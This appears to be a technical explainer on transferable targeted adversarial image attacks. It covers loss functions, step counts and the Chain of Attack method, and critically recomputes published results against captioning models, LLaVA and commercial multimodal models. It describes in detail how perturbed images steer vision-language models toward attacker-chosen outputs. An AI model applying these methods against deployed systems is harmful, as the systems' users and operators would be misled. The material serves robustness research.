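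The precision of the target may matter too. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, proposes that attacks transfer less well the more precisely the attacker specifies the output. CIFAR-10 has ten possible labels, but a speech recogniser could produce about 10²⁶ different sequences of five English words. Captions are similarly open-ended, and vision-language attacks usually count as successful if the answer is close enough to the target, so their success rates are not comparable with those for a single ImageNet label.

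### Stopping too early

Studies of targeted transfer, like those of untargeted attacks, had typically used 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted success levels off quickly but targeted success keeps rising for much longer. They attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, combining momentum with the image-transformation methods TIM and DIM. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim model classified as the target label when the attack used either cross-entropy or a simpler *logit loss*.

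| Surrogate and victim | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
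| | Logit | 3.3 | 8.7 | 11.2 |

For the first pair of models, the two losses look almost equally good after 20 steps, but the logit loss leads by 30 points after 300. The choice of models still matters a lot, since attacks run for 300 steps on VGG-16 transfer less well than attacks run for 20 steps on ResNet-50.

Most of the improvement after step 20 probably came from choosing better directions within the budget, rather than from moving pixel values farther from the original. Each step changed a pixel value by 2 levels, so eight steps in the same direction would use up the whole budget of 16.

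More steps alone weren't enough. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks still transferred poorly with only momentum or TIM, but transferred substantially better with only DIM. DIM randomly alters the image before computing each gradient, so in a longer run the perturbation is optimized on more versions of the image.

This may help explain the earlier failures. Liu and colleagues ran their untargeted optimisation for 100 steps, by which point the loss had levelled off. If they ran the targeted version for as long, too few steps can't be the only reason it failed. Their method also lacked random transformations, and transfer may still improve after the loss on the surrogate levels off.

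Short runs can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In an easier test, with several surrogates and a victim of similar architecture, the Po+Trip loss beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

### Why the logit loss keeps working

A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If zⱼ is the score of class j and t is the target, the target's probability is

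pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy for the target is −log pₜ, and its slope with respect to the target's score is

∂(−log pₜ)/∂zₜ = −1 + pₜ

The logit loss skips the softmax and is just −zₜ, where zₜ is the target's score, so its slope with respect to zₜ is always −1. Cross-entropy's slope is also negative, because raising the target's score lowers both losses, but it approaches zero as the surrogate's probability for the target approaches 1.

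In the example above, aeroplane starts with a probability of about 0.0003, so the cross-entropy slope has a size of 0.9997. When aeroplane reaches a score of 10 and becomes the surrogate's answer, its probability is 0.88 and the slope's size has dropped to 0.12. At a score of 16, the slope's size is 0.0003. The cross-entropy slope therefore shrinks over the range of scores where further increases would have made the victim answer aeroplane too, while the slope of the logit loss stays the same size throughout.

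Zhao and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's poor results to this fading of the gradient, but the formula alone doesn't show that fading is the cause. These attacks step by the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when every entry shrinks by the same factor. Momentum also divides each gradient by its size, which cancels the fading. If a program omits that division, fading can still do harm because later gradients barely change the running total. Fading can also cause rounding errors when the target's probability is extremely close to 1.

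The two losses also point in different directions. Written out for the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is

∇ₓ(−log pₜ) = −(1 − pₜ) · [ ∇ₓzₜ − Σⱼ≠ₜ qⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ ]

where qⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ) is class j's share of the probability that the target doesn't have. The factor in front is the one that fades. The bracket raises the target's score and lowers a weighted average of its rivals' scores. When aeroplane has a score of 10 in the example, the similar breed carries 98% of that weight. Much of cross-entropy's effort can therefore go into beating the surrogate's strongest rival class, which may not be the victim's. The logit loss only raises the target.

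One result supports this second explanation. Zhao and colleagues tried the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes, and it did consistently worse than the logit loss. The slope of the Carlini-Wagner loss doesn't fade gradually, but it can drop to zero once the target leads by a preset margin, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The logit loss has its largest advantage over cross-entropy on difficult targets. It succeeds about twice as often when the target is the class the classifier ranks last (52.8% against 25.1%), but cross-entropy does slightly better when the target is the class ranked second (89.9% against 83.8%).

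Later work shows that cross-entropy attacks can improve if they switch to another objective. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes finished targeted images using the surrogate's inner layers. For images computed with cross-entropy on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16, this raises success from 11.3% to 50.3%, so the original attack had evidently stalled well short of what the budget allowed. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3, however, fine-tuning raises success only from 3.9% to 13.6%.

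The logit loss also has a drawback, because its value can grow without limit. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards cosine similarity between the features of the whole image and those of a part of it. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the logit loss can outweigh it. The paper gives this as the reason the added term helped less with the logit loss.

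### Vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models still benefit from many steps, even though the cosine similarity they usually maximise involves no softmax and no rival classes.

Xie and colleagues tested Chain of Attack, which adds fresh captions to the PGD loop, with different numbers of steps. The victim was UniDiffuser, which can generate both images and text. The average CLIP score between its answers and the target texts was 40.2 for unaltered images, 61.8 after 10 steps, 73.7 after 50 and 75.2 after 100. Ten steps achieved about 62% of the total gain, while going from 50 to 100 added only 1.5 points. Short runs therefore seem to underfit, meaning that the attack hasn't yet made full use of the surrogate. The results show no sign of overfitting, but they cover only one victim model and stop at 100 steps.

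*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer runs on six commercial models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. Its attack, IAU-FOA, uses five surrogates and makes the altered image resemble a target picture both as a whole and in its details. Each commercial model describes the altered image and the target picture, and the attack succeeds if GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

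They used 100 image pairs per model, so each number of steps produced 600 verdicts.

| Steps | Mean success | Successes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% | 417 |
| 300 | 85.5% | 513 |
| 400 | 82.5% | 495 |
| 500 | 84.5% | 507 |

### The dip at 400 steps

Success was lower on all six models at 400 steps than at 300. The drop is consistent with overfitting, but it amounts to only 18 fewer successes out of 600, or 3 percentage points. If all 600 outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six.

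The six models' results aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. All six probably received the same altered images. If so, three images that stopped working on every model would account for all 18 lost successes and lower each model's rate by exactly 3 points. Using the same image pairs at each number of steps should reduce the noise in the comparison, but the attack also randomly changes brightness and colour, so repeating it with the same settings would give somewhat different results.

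The result at 500 steps is also evidence against overfitting. Success recovered to within one point of the 300-step result, with two models above their 300-step rate, one level with it and three below. If overfitting built up with each step, success should have fallen further. The 300-step result was also probably due partly to luck, because it was the highest of several noisy results.

The choice of image pairs matters more than the dip. On 1,000 pairs, the same attack with 300 steps averaged 75.0% on these six models, 10.5 points below its result on 100 pairs. The smaller set may have been unusually easy. Jia and colleagues also chose several of the attack's settings in tests on 100 pairs per model, which could have inflated the 100-pair result.

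Success most likely levels off by about 300 steps and then fluctuates. Overfitting may cause a small loss after that, but this experiment is too small to detect it. The 16-point gain between 100 and 300 steps is hard to explain by chance. Even if the 600 verdicts were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the gain would be more than two and a half times the typical chance variation.

### When more steps help

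Extra steps help most when the target is far from the original answer, the loss still gives a useful gradient after the surrogate predicts the target, and random transformations keep the attack from overfitting to one version of the image. IAU-FOA succeeded on 67.5% of the 100 pairs after 300 steps without random changes of brightness and colour, and on 69.5% after 100 steps with them, although each of those 100 steps averaged gradients over five altered copies.

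Many steps don't make an attack succeed if its objective transfers badly. Jia and colleagues ran seven attacks, including their own, with the same surrogates, budget and number of steps. Average success on the six commercial models ranged from 0.1% for Chain of Attack to 75.0% for IAU-FOA. They ran the other groups' methods themselves, but the differences are too large for the number of steps to be the main factor.

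A better objective can also raise targeted success without adding steps. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, limited their attacks to ten steps. When transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a standard targeted attack with momentum made DenseNet-121 misclassify 44.7% of images but produced the target label for only 3.0%. When they also made the image resemble the target class in five of ResNet-50's inner layers, targeted success rose to 57.9%. This required training a small helper classifier for each layer and target class before the attack.

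A single step has none of these advantages. Liu and colleagues point out that all the images a one-step method can make from a given gradient lie along one line, so the attacker can change only how far to go. An untargeted attack succeeds if that line leaves the region of the correct class, but a targeted attack needs it to pass through the region of one chosen class, on a model the attacker can't see. Switching to the logit loss would help little, because cross-entropy's gradient hasn't begun to fade at the original image. If a new targeted attack beats FGSM, its entire lead may therefore come from taking more steps.

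## How does Chain of Attack use intermediate captions?

Chain of Attack captions the altered image at every step and mixes the caption into the embedding that it compares with its fixed target.

### The fixed-target attacks it builds on

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Yunqing Zhao, Tianyu Pang and colleagues tested two ways to make a vision-language model answer with a sentence the attacker has chosen. Both use a surrogate model and alter an image to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and a fixed target embedding. In MF-it, the target is the text encoder's embedding of the chosen sentence. In MF-ii, a text-to-image model generates a picture from that sentence, and the target is the image encoder's embedding of the picture.

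Yunqing Zhao and colleagues found that MF-it transferred worse than MF-ii, and they attribute this to overfitting. Both attacks use 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that CLIP keeps images and texts in somewhat separate regions of its embedding space. The same researchers found that the similarity between matching images and texts was mostly near 0.3, far below the maximum of 1. An attack that pushes this similarity well above 0.3 gives the image an embedding unlike an ordinary photograph's, and another model may not respond to it the same way. MF-ii avoids this problem because its target is the embedding of a picture.

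Xie and colleagues later ran both attacks on five victim models, and their results mostly agree. On UniDiffuser, MF-ii reached an average CLIP score of 70.0 and MF-it 65.6. On SmallCap, a captioning model, the scores were 65.8 and 55.8. On ViECap, another captioning model, MF-it scored slightly higher (77.0 against 75.4), but MF-ii had more successes when a language model judged the answers. On two versions of LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, neither attack raised the score by as much as one point.

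### Pairing each image with a text

Xie and colleagues argue that an image-only or text-only target aligns the meaning too coarsely. Chain of Attack therefore pairs every image with a text and prepares most of this material before the attack begins.

The target starts as a caption drawn at random from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. These captions often include details that no picture could show, so GPT-4 cuts the caption down to its verbs and objects. In one example, it removes "to learn how to play" from a caption about a girl taking a tennis lesson. The image generator Stable Diffusion then creates the target image from the shortened caption.

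The original image comes from ImageNet, and an image-to-text model writes a description of it. This model is MiniGPT-4 according to the paper's main text, but GPT-4 according to the supplement.

Next, the attack blends each image embedding with the embedding of its text. Xie and colleagues call the result a *modality-aware embedding*. With a for the weight on the image, the blends for the original and the target are

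F = a · Eᵥ(original image) + (1 − a) · Eₜ(original text)

F_ref = a · Eᵥ(target image) + (1 − a) · Eₜ(target text)

The pseudocode scales both blends to length 1. If an image and its text have a similarity of 0.3 and equal weight, their blend has a similarity of 0.81 to each. Moving an image towards F_ref therefore moves it towards both the target picture, as MF-ii does, and the target text, as MF-it does.

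### One step of the attack

With F and F_ref in hand, the attack repeats five operations:

1. It adds the current perturbation to the original image and computes the image embedding.
2. A captioning model writes a caption for the altered image.
3. The text encoder turns the caption into an embedding, and the attack blends it with the image embedding, using the same weight a as before. The result is F_adv.
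4. The attack compares F_adv with F_ref and F.
5. It computes the gradient with respect to the perturbation and takes one PGD step.

The captioning model is *ClipCap* (2021). It uses a small network to convert an image's CLIP embedding into several vectors of the kind that the language model GPT-2 uses for words. GPT-2 then generates the caption from these vectors.

In the pseudocode, ClipCap generates the caption from the surrogate's embedding of the altered image. The caption can't contain any information about the image that the embedding lacks, so it isn't an independent description. It does reflect what ClipCap learned about how people describe pictures, and some changes to the image are too small to alter its wording.

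For the comparison in operation 4, Xie and colleagues use an objective that they call *Targeted Contrastive Matching*. Following the pseudocode, it is

L = max( F_ref · F_adv − β (F · F_adv) + γ, 0 )

The first term is the similarity to the target, which the attack raises, and the second is the similarity to the original, which it lowers. The weight β sets how much the second term counts, and the margin γ is a constant. The objective is a *hinge*, meaning that it equals this sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

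Suppose β is 0.6. If the similarity to the target is 0.3 and the similarity to the original is 1, the first two terms add up to 0.3 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.3. If the attack later brings these similarities to 0.7 and 0.5, the sum rises to 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The pseudocode in Xie and colleagues' supplement differs from the algorithm printed beside it in several ways.

| Detail | Printed algorithm | Pseudocode |
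|---|---|---|
| Starting perturbation | Random | Zero |
| Current image | Previous altered image plus the perturbation | Original image plus the perturbation |
| Similarity terms | Inside norm bars | No norm bars |
| PGD step | Follows the gradient | Follows the sign of the gradient |

The pseudocode's version of the current image is more plausible, because adding a new perturbation to an image that already contains the previous one could change pixel values by more than the budget allows. The description below follows the pseudocode.

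### One published chain

Xie and colleagues show captions from successive points in several attack runs. One run starts from a photograph of chickens in a grassy enclosure, with the target text "A close up of a vase with flowers."

| Caption of the altered image | CLIP score against the target text |
|---|---|
| "Rooster in the garden" | 60.5 |
| "A girl with flowers" | 74.6 |
| "A bouquet of flowers in a shop window" | 74.2 |
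| "Flowers in a vase by person" | 80.6 |

ClipCap produced the captions about the girl and the shop window when the image embedding lay somewhere between chickens and flowers. Nobody chose either as a goal. The attack computed F_ref once, before the first step, and F_ref represented a vase of flowers throughout.

Xie and colleagues say the CLIP score between the caption and the target text increases through the chain, but it falls by 0.4 between the second and third captions. The score can fall because it isn't part of the objective. The objective compares blends of images and texts, and each step adjusts only the image.

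For the finished image, UniDiffuser produced exactly the target sentence, and ViECap came within two words of it. SmallCap produced "A picture of flowers on a table", which scores 76.6, lower than the last caption in the chain. The intermediate captions are a rough guide to what a victim model will output. All the illustrated runs end near their targets, so they don't show what the captions look like when an attack fails.

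Another experiment produced intermediate descriptions that moved from the target back toward the original. Xie and colleagues took a finished adversarial image and added random noise to it. The image had been made from a photograph of a person holding a carp, and its target was a man flying a kite. With little noise, UniDiffuser's description was of a man flying a kite. As the noise increased, the description changed to a man holding a kite in the grass, and then to a man holding a fish in the grass. Here too the intermediate descriptions combined parts of the original and the target, although no one had specified the combination.

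### What the caption does to the gradient

Xie and colleagues say that the new captions enrich the meaning of the perturbation, but they give no formula for the effect. The derivation below follows from their pseudocode but is not theirs.

No gradient passes through the caption. The pseudocode treats it as ordinary text, splitting it into tokens and encoding them afresh, so its embedding is constant within a step. The caption provides no useful gradient because a tiny change to a pixel value either leaves the wording unchanged or changes a whole word.

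Let v be the surrogate's embedding of the current image, u the same embedding scaled to length 1, and c the caption's embedding, also of length 1. Then define

m = a u + (1 − a) c

f = m / |m|

g = F_ref − β F

f is the blend F_adv scaled to length 1. When the hinge term is positive, the objective is f · g + γ, so the attack pushes f towards g.

Stretching m changes its length but not its direction, so it has no effect on f. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves the corresponding result for cosine similarity, which is that the gradient keeps only the part perpendicular to the embedding. Applied to m, this gives

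∇ₘ(f · g) = ( g − (f · g) f ) / |m|

The image enters m with weight a, so the gradient with respect to u is a times this expression. Because u has a fixed length too, the same rule applies a second time and removes everything that points along u. The vector f consists of a part along u and a part along c. The u part disappears, and what remains is

∇ᵥL = a / (|v| |m|) · [ g − k c ]⊥ᵤ

k = (1 − a)(f · g) / |m|

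The brackets with ⊥ᵤ mean the part perpendicular to u. The fraction in front is positive and scales every entry of the gradient equally, even after the gradient passes back through the encoder to the pixels, so the sign step removes it. The caption can therefore affect the direction of a step only through the term k c.

The gradient contains a push away from the current caption if k is positive, or a pull back towards it if k is negative. Since a is between 0 and 1, k has the same sign as f · g.

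The earlier example gives a sense of the size. Let the image and the caption have equal weight, so a = 0.5, and let their similarity u · c be 0.3, in line with the measurements for matching pairs. Then

|m|² = 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.65

and |m| is about 0.81. With β = 0.6, the two situations from before give the following values.

| Similarity to the target | Similarity to the original | f · g | k |
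|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If the original and target blends have a similarity of 0.3, g has a length of 1, and the caption term is about a fifth to a quarter as long before the part along u is removed. The caption term changes the direction noticeably, but most of the direction still comes from the fixed vectors F_ref and F.

The weight on the text strongly affects k. With f · g at 0.4 and u · c at 0.3, k is 0.04 if the image has 90% of the weight and 0.39 if it has 10%. If the image has all the weight, k is zero and the captions have no effect. If β is also zero, the objective reduces to that of MF-ii, as long as the hinge is active.

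### Early and late in the run

The early pull towards the caption only partly offsets the push away from the original text that g already contains. Suppose the current image and caption still match the originals exactly, as in the first row of the table. The term −β F then contributes −0.37c, and −k c adds back 0.19c. The net effect is a push away from the caption about half as strong as the one in g alone.

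β cancels out of the gradient at this point because the similarity to the original is at its maximum of 1, where its slope is zero. The first step would therefore depend only on F_ref and the caption. In practice, ClipCap's first caption will probably differ from the prepared description, so the cancellation won't be exact.

Once f · g is positive, the caption term pushes the image away from whatever the current caption describes. For example, g might give equal weight to boys and baseball, each a separate direction in the embedding space. If the current caption mentions only baseball, c points along baseball. With k = 0.25, the gradient gives boys a weight of 1 and baseball a weight of 0.75, so the image moves more towards the missing boys than towards baseball.

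Real embeddings don't separate so neatly. If the caption already resembles the whole target text, subtracting it only weakens the pull towards that text. This could keep the attack from optimizing too heavily for matching words, which transferred poorly in MF-it, or it could remove pressure that would have helped.

The formula also applies to an attack that writes one caption at the start and never updates it. c then always describes the original image, and a positive k pushes the altered image away from that description. If the attack updates the caption, a positive k pushes the image away from the latest description instead. Updating also tends to increase k, because a caption that resembles the target raises f · g. Experiments are needed to determine which version transfers better, because the formula describes only the gradient on the surrogate, not the victim.

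Because c and k change during the attack, g − k c changes too. The caption can therefore shift the direction in which the image embedding moves from one step to the next.

### The margin and the hinge

The margin γ only determines when the hinge closes. While the hinge is open, γ adds a constant to f · g, which doesn't change the gradient, so two runs that differ only in their margins take identical steps as long as both hinges stay open. The hinge closes once f · g falls to −γ or below, and the gradient is then zero.

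A hinge is usually part of an objective that training minimises, where it removes the gradient for examples the model already handles well enough. Chain of Attack maximises its objective, so the hinge instead removes the gradient when the image performs worst.

The pseudocode sets the margin to 1 − β, and β and the margin add up to 1 in every row of the test that Xie and colleagues published. The last column below, derived from the formula, gives the similarity to the target at which the hinge becomes nonzero when the current blend is identical to the original.

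| β | Margin γ | Sum | Similarity to the target must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Xie and colleagues recommend a margin below 0.5 and say that larger ones may reduce performance. But β falls whenever the margin rises in these rows, so any difference between the rows could equally come from β.

The example with f · g at −0.3 has a nonzero gradient only if the margin is above 0.3, which is true only in the last row. With the other three settings, the pseudocode would start from a zero perturbation, compute a zero gradient and never change the image. A first caption that differs from the prepared description would help a little. If it lowered the similarity to the original from 1 to 0.8, the first row would need a similarity to the target above 0.62 instead of above 0.8.

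The published scores don't suggest that attacks got stuck in this way. On each of the four victim models, the four settings produced average CLIP scores within 1.3 points of one another, and on ViECap, SmallCap and UniDiffuser all four scored far above unaltered images. Either the initial similarities were high enough to give the hinge a nonzero gradient, or the code that produced the results differed from the pseudocode.

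The norm bars in the printed equation don't resolve this. If they mean an absolute value, the hinge never outputs zero, because an absolute value plus a positive margin is always above zero. But maximising the absolute value of −0.3 means making it more negative, which would move the image away from the target.

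## How much do the intermediate captions add?

Xie and colleagues report that Chain of Attack beat four rival attacks on all five victim models they tested. The intermediate captions account for only part of that lead. In the only experiment that adds them separately, they raised the average CLIP score on UniDiffuser from 71.3 to 73.8.

### The original comparison

Xie and colleagues computed every image on a single surrogate, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, using 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They showed each finished image once to each victim: the captioning models ViECap and SmallCap, UniDiffuser, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA needs a question as well as an image, so they asked it what the image contained.

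The strongest competing methods were MF-it and MF-ii, which aim at a fixed text embedding and a fixed image embedding. Both also take 100 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether a chain of captions beats a single gradient step. The other two, AttackBard and Mix.Attack, barely changed the answers of most victim models, and Xie and colleagues give no step counts for them.

| Victim | Unaltered images | MF-it | MF-ii | Chain of Attack |
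|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| SmallCap | 48.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| UniDiffuser | 40.2 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-7B | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-13B | 44.3 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.8 |

These are average CLIP scores between the victim's answer and the target text. Chain of Attack has the highest score in every row, but its lead over the next-best attack ranges from 5.3 points on ViECap to half a point on LLaVA-13B, where AttackBard came second with 45.3.

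Some of the LLaVA figures look like copying errors. Each attack has six scores, one for each of five CLIP text encoders and one for their average. AttackBard's six scores on LLaVA-7B are identical to its six on LLaVA-13B, and the same is true of Mix.Attack. In their supplement, Xie and colleagues also test the commercial model GPT-4o, and Chain of Attack's six scores on it are identical to its six on LLaVA-7B. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the GPT-4o scores shouldn't count as evidence.

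### Recomputing the success rates

Because CLIP scores don't show whether an attack worked, Xie and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to grade each answer. An answer similar to the target text gets 1, one unrelated to both the target and the original gets 0.5, and one that still resembles the original gets 0. Their targeted success rate, "Target", is the average grade, and "Fool" is the share of answers graded above 0.

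The half credit makes "Target" hard to interpret. An attack that always produced irrelevant answers, and never once the target, would score 50%. But the two published rates contain enough information to undo this. If h is the share of full hits and u the share of answers that were merely wrong, then

Target = h + u/2

Fool = h + u

h = 2 · Target − Fool

The last line is calculated from the published figures, but Xie and colleagues don't do this calculation. It assumes that "Target" is the average grade, as their equation states. The numbers support this. Under that definition, "Target" must be at least half of "Fool", and it is for all 25 combinations of attack and victim. On the two LLaVA models it is only slightly more than half for every attack, which would be a strange coincidence if "Target" were a plain count of hits.

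| Victim | MF-ii: Target / Fool | MF-ii: full hits | Chain of Attack: Target / Fool | Chain of Attack: full hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 76.6 / 85.8 | 67.4% | 98.4 / 99.5 | 97.3% |
| SmallCap | 47.1 / 52.2 | 42.0% | 56.8 / 66.5 | 47.1% |
| UniDiffuser | 90.0 / 98.4 | 81.6% | 94.2 / 98.9 | 89.5% |
| LLaVA-7B | 2.6 / 4.7 | 0.5% | 14.5 / 28.4 | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-13B | 3.6 / 6.9 | 0.3% | 12.3 / 24.3 | 0.3% |

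After the correction, Chain of Attack's lead over MF-ii grows on ViECap and UniDiffuser but shrinks from 9.7 points to 5.1 on SmallCap. On LLaVA the lead is only 0.1 points, which rounding in the published rates could easily produce. Xie and colleagues illustrate two successful targeted attacks on LLaVA, in one of which the model mistakes part of a large sea animal for a cat, but such successes must have been rare.

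Chain of Attack did fool LLaVA-7B more often, on 28.4% of images against 4.7% for MF-ii, so it disrupted this model's output more without steering it any better toward the target. The gap was smaller in a supplementary test, where Xie and colleagues had LLaVA-13B classify ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was 97.6% on unaltered images, 41.7% under MF-ii and 39.4% under Chain of Attack. On TextVQA questions, accuracy fell from 67% to 42% under MF-ii and 33% under Chain of Attack. MF-ii does far more damage here than its fooling rate of 6.9% would suggest, probably because naming the wrong breed of dog is a classification error, while a caption with the wrong breed still resembles the original.

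The standard for a full hit is also fairly loose. In one example, the target was a view from an airplane over a mountainous region, and GPT-4 gave full marks to "An aerial view of mountains in the desert." The grading instructions also contain a mistake. They require the generated text to resemble "the actual generated text" to earn a 1, but this should presumably be the target text. In the examples that Xie and colleagues print, GPT-4 still compared the answers with the target.

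### Adding one part at a time

The best evidence about the captions comes from an experiment by Xie and colleagues, who started from MF-ii and added the parts of Chain of Attack in turn. They attacked UniDiffuser. The last column again comes from the formula above.

| Version | CLIP score | Target | Full hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 70.0 | 90.0 | 81.6% |
| With blended image and text embeddings | 71.3 | 90.6 | 82.5% |
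| With fresh captions too | 73.8 | 91.7 | 84.7% |
| With the contrastive objective too | 75.2 | 94.2 | 89.5% |

The captions add 2.5 of the 5.2 points gained in CLIP score, more than any other addition. They add 2.2 of the 7.9 points gained in full hits, while the contrastive objective, which also pushes the image away from its original meaning, adds 4.8. If the test used 1,000 images and the results were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 2.2 points, in either direction, a little under one time in five, and a difference of at least 4.8 points less than one time in 500. Running both versions on the same images should make the comparison somewhat more reliable than this.

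Even if the 2.2 points are real, they may not come from describing the altered image. Xie and colleagues don't specify which text, if any, the second version blends with the altered image, so the third version might both add a caption and update it as the image changes. Either change could be responsible.

Two controls would distinguish between these explanations. The first uses the caption written for the original image at all 100 steps. If the attack worked just as well, updating the caption would be unnecessary. The second uses a random caption, taken from an unrelated picture at each step. If that also worked just as well, the benefit would come from mixing any text vector into the comparison, whatever its wording. This is plausible because the gradient formula derived earlier contains a caption term regardless of what the caption describes.

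The order in which the components were added also matters, because no version has the contrastive objective without the captions. Their effects may partly overlap, since both can push the image away from its original description. No version isolates the effect of having GPT-4 shorten the target text, either. UniDiffuser was also already easy to attack, with MF-ii hitting the target in more than 80% of attempts. There is no such breakdown for LLaVA, where a better method would have had more room to improve.

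### A different weight for each victim

Xie and colleagues tried five values of a, the image's weight in each blend, on four of the victims. The scores in their main comparison match those from the best value for each victim: 0.1 for ViECap, 0.3 for UniDiffuser, 0.5 for LLaVA-7B and 0.7 for SmallCap. Picking the best value this way requires seeing the victim's answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the victim.

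This tuning raises the scores only slightly. With equal weights everywhere, the scores would have been 80.6 on ViECap, 74.9 on UniDiffuser, 48.7 on LLaVA-7B and 66.8 on SmallCap, still ahead of every rival. On LLaVA-7B, however, the score is 48.7 at 0.5 but 45.7 at 0.7 and 46.2 at 0.3, so nearly all of the attack's lead there depends on one value out of five.

ViECap's score rises steadily, from 76.7 to 82.3, as the text gains weight, but the captions may not be the cause, because the same setting also controls how much the target text counts in the target. ViECap may respond well to a textual target, since it was the only victim on which MF-it, which aims at the target text directly, had a clearly higher CLIP score than MF-ii.

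The pseudocode by Xie and colleagues uses one variable for both the blending weight and the PGD step size, but their main text gives a step size of 1. If the code behind the results followed the pseudocode, changing the blending weight also changed how far the image moved at each step.

### How close are the victims to the surrogate?

All five victims use an image encoder from the CLIP family. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists UniDiffuser's encoder as CLIP ViT-B/32, which is closely related to the surrogate but cuts the picture into larger patches, and LLaVA's as the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. ViECap and SmallCap also build on CLIP. ViECap writes its captions with GPT-2, as does ClipCap, the captioning model inside the attack.

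This counts as transfer because the attack had no access to the victims' gradients. But the transfer was from one CLIP model to another, so we can't tell from these five victims whether the images would fool a model with an unrelated encoder. The attack did well on UniDiffuser and almost never produced the target output on LLaVA, which fits the idea that transfer works better when the encoders are more similar.

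Xie and colleagues conclude instead that models with more parameters are harder to attack. UniDiffuser and LLaVA differ in both size and encoder, so the study's data can't separate the two effects. But size alone is a poor explanation, because Wang, Luo and colleagues later used Chain of Attack to hit the target about 80% of the time on three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255 hardly helped. In tests by Xie and colleagues, average CLIP scores rose by at most 0.8 points on any victim model, and by 0.2 on LLaVA-13B. The attack's failure to control LLaVA is more likely due to a mismatch between LLaVA's encoder and the surrogate than to a small budget.

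The surrogate's own text encoder is one of the five that produce the CLIP score, which could bias the comparison. This overlap made no visible difference on UniDiffuser, where Chain of Attack led MF-ii by 5.1 points when scored with that encoder and by 4.9 to 6.1 points with the other four.

### Reruns by other groups

Independent runs of the two attacks gave less favourable results. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared them on six open models, using 1,000 images, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps for both. They adopted the GPT-4 judge, but their targeted rates can't include half credit, so they presumably count only full hits and need no correction. An attack called BSR fooled UniDiffuser on 72.3% of images with a targeted rate of 18.0%, and half credit would have made that rate at least 36%.

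| Victim | MF-ii: hits | Chain of Attack: hits | MF-ii: fooled | Chain of Attack: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 72.1% | 73.2% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 84.0% | 81.3% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 81.0% | 78.7% | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| LLaVA | 61.0% | 42.4% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.6% | 10.6% | 49.9% | 60.3% |

Chain of Attack fooled all six models more often than MF-ii did, but it hit the target more often only on UniDiffuser, the model Xie and colleagues had used to test the attack's components. On BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, its hit rate was 2 to 3 points lower, despite slightly higher CLIP scores. These three models share one type of image encoder, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. On LLaVA, its hit rate was nearly 19 points lower, a gap far too large to be chance.

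One would expect more fooling but fewer hits from an objective that rewards leaving the original meaning as well as reaching the target. An image can earn the first reward without getting near the target. Giving half credit for fooling the model without hitting the target would hide this difference. On LLaVA-NeXT, it would put Chain of Attack ahead by about 35 to 33, even though MF-ii hit the target about 1.5 times as often.

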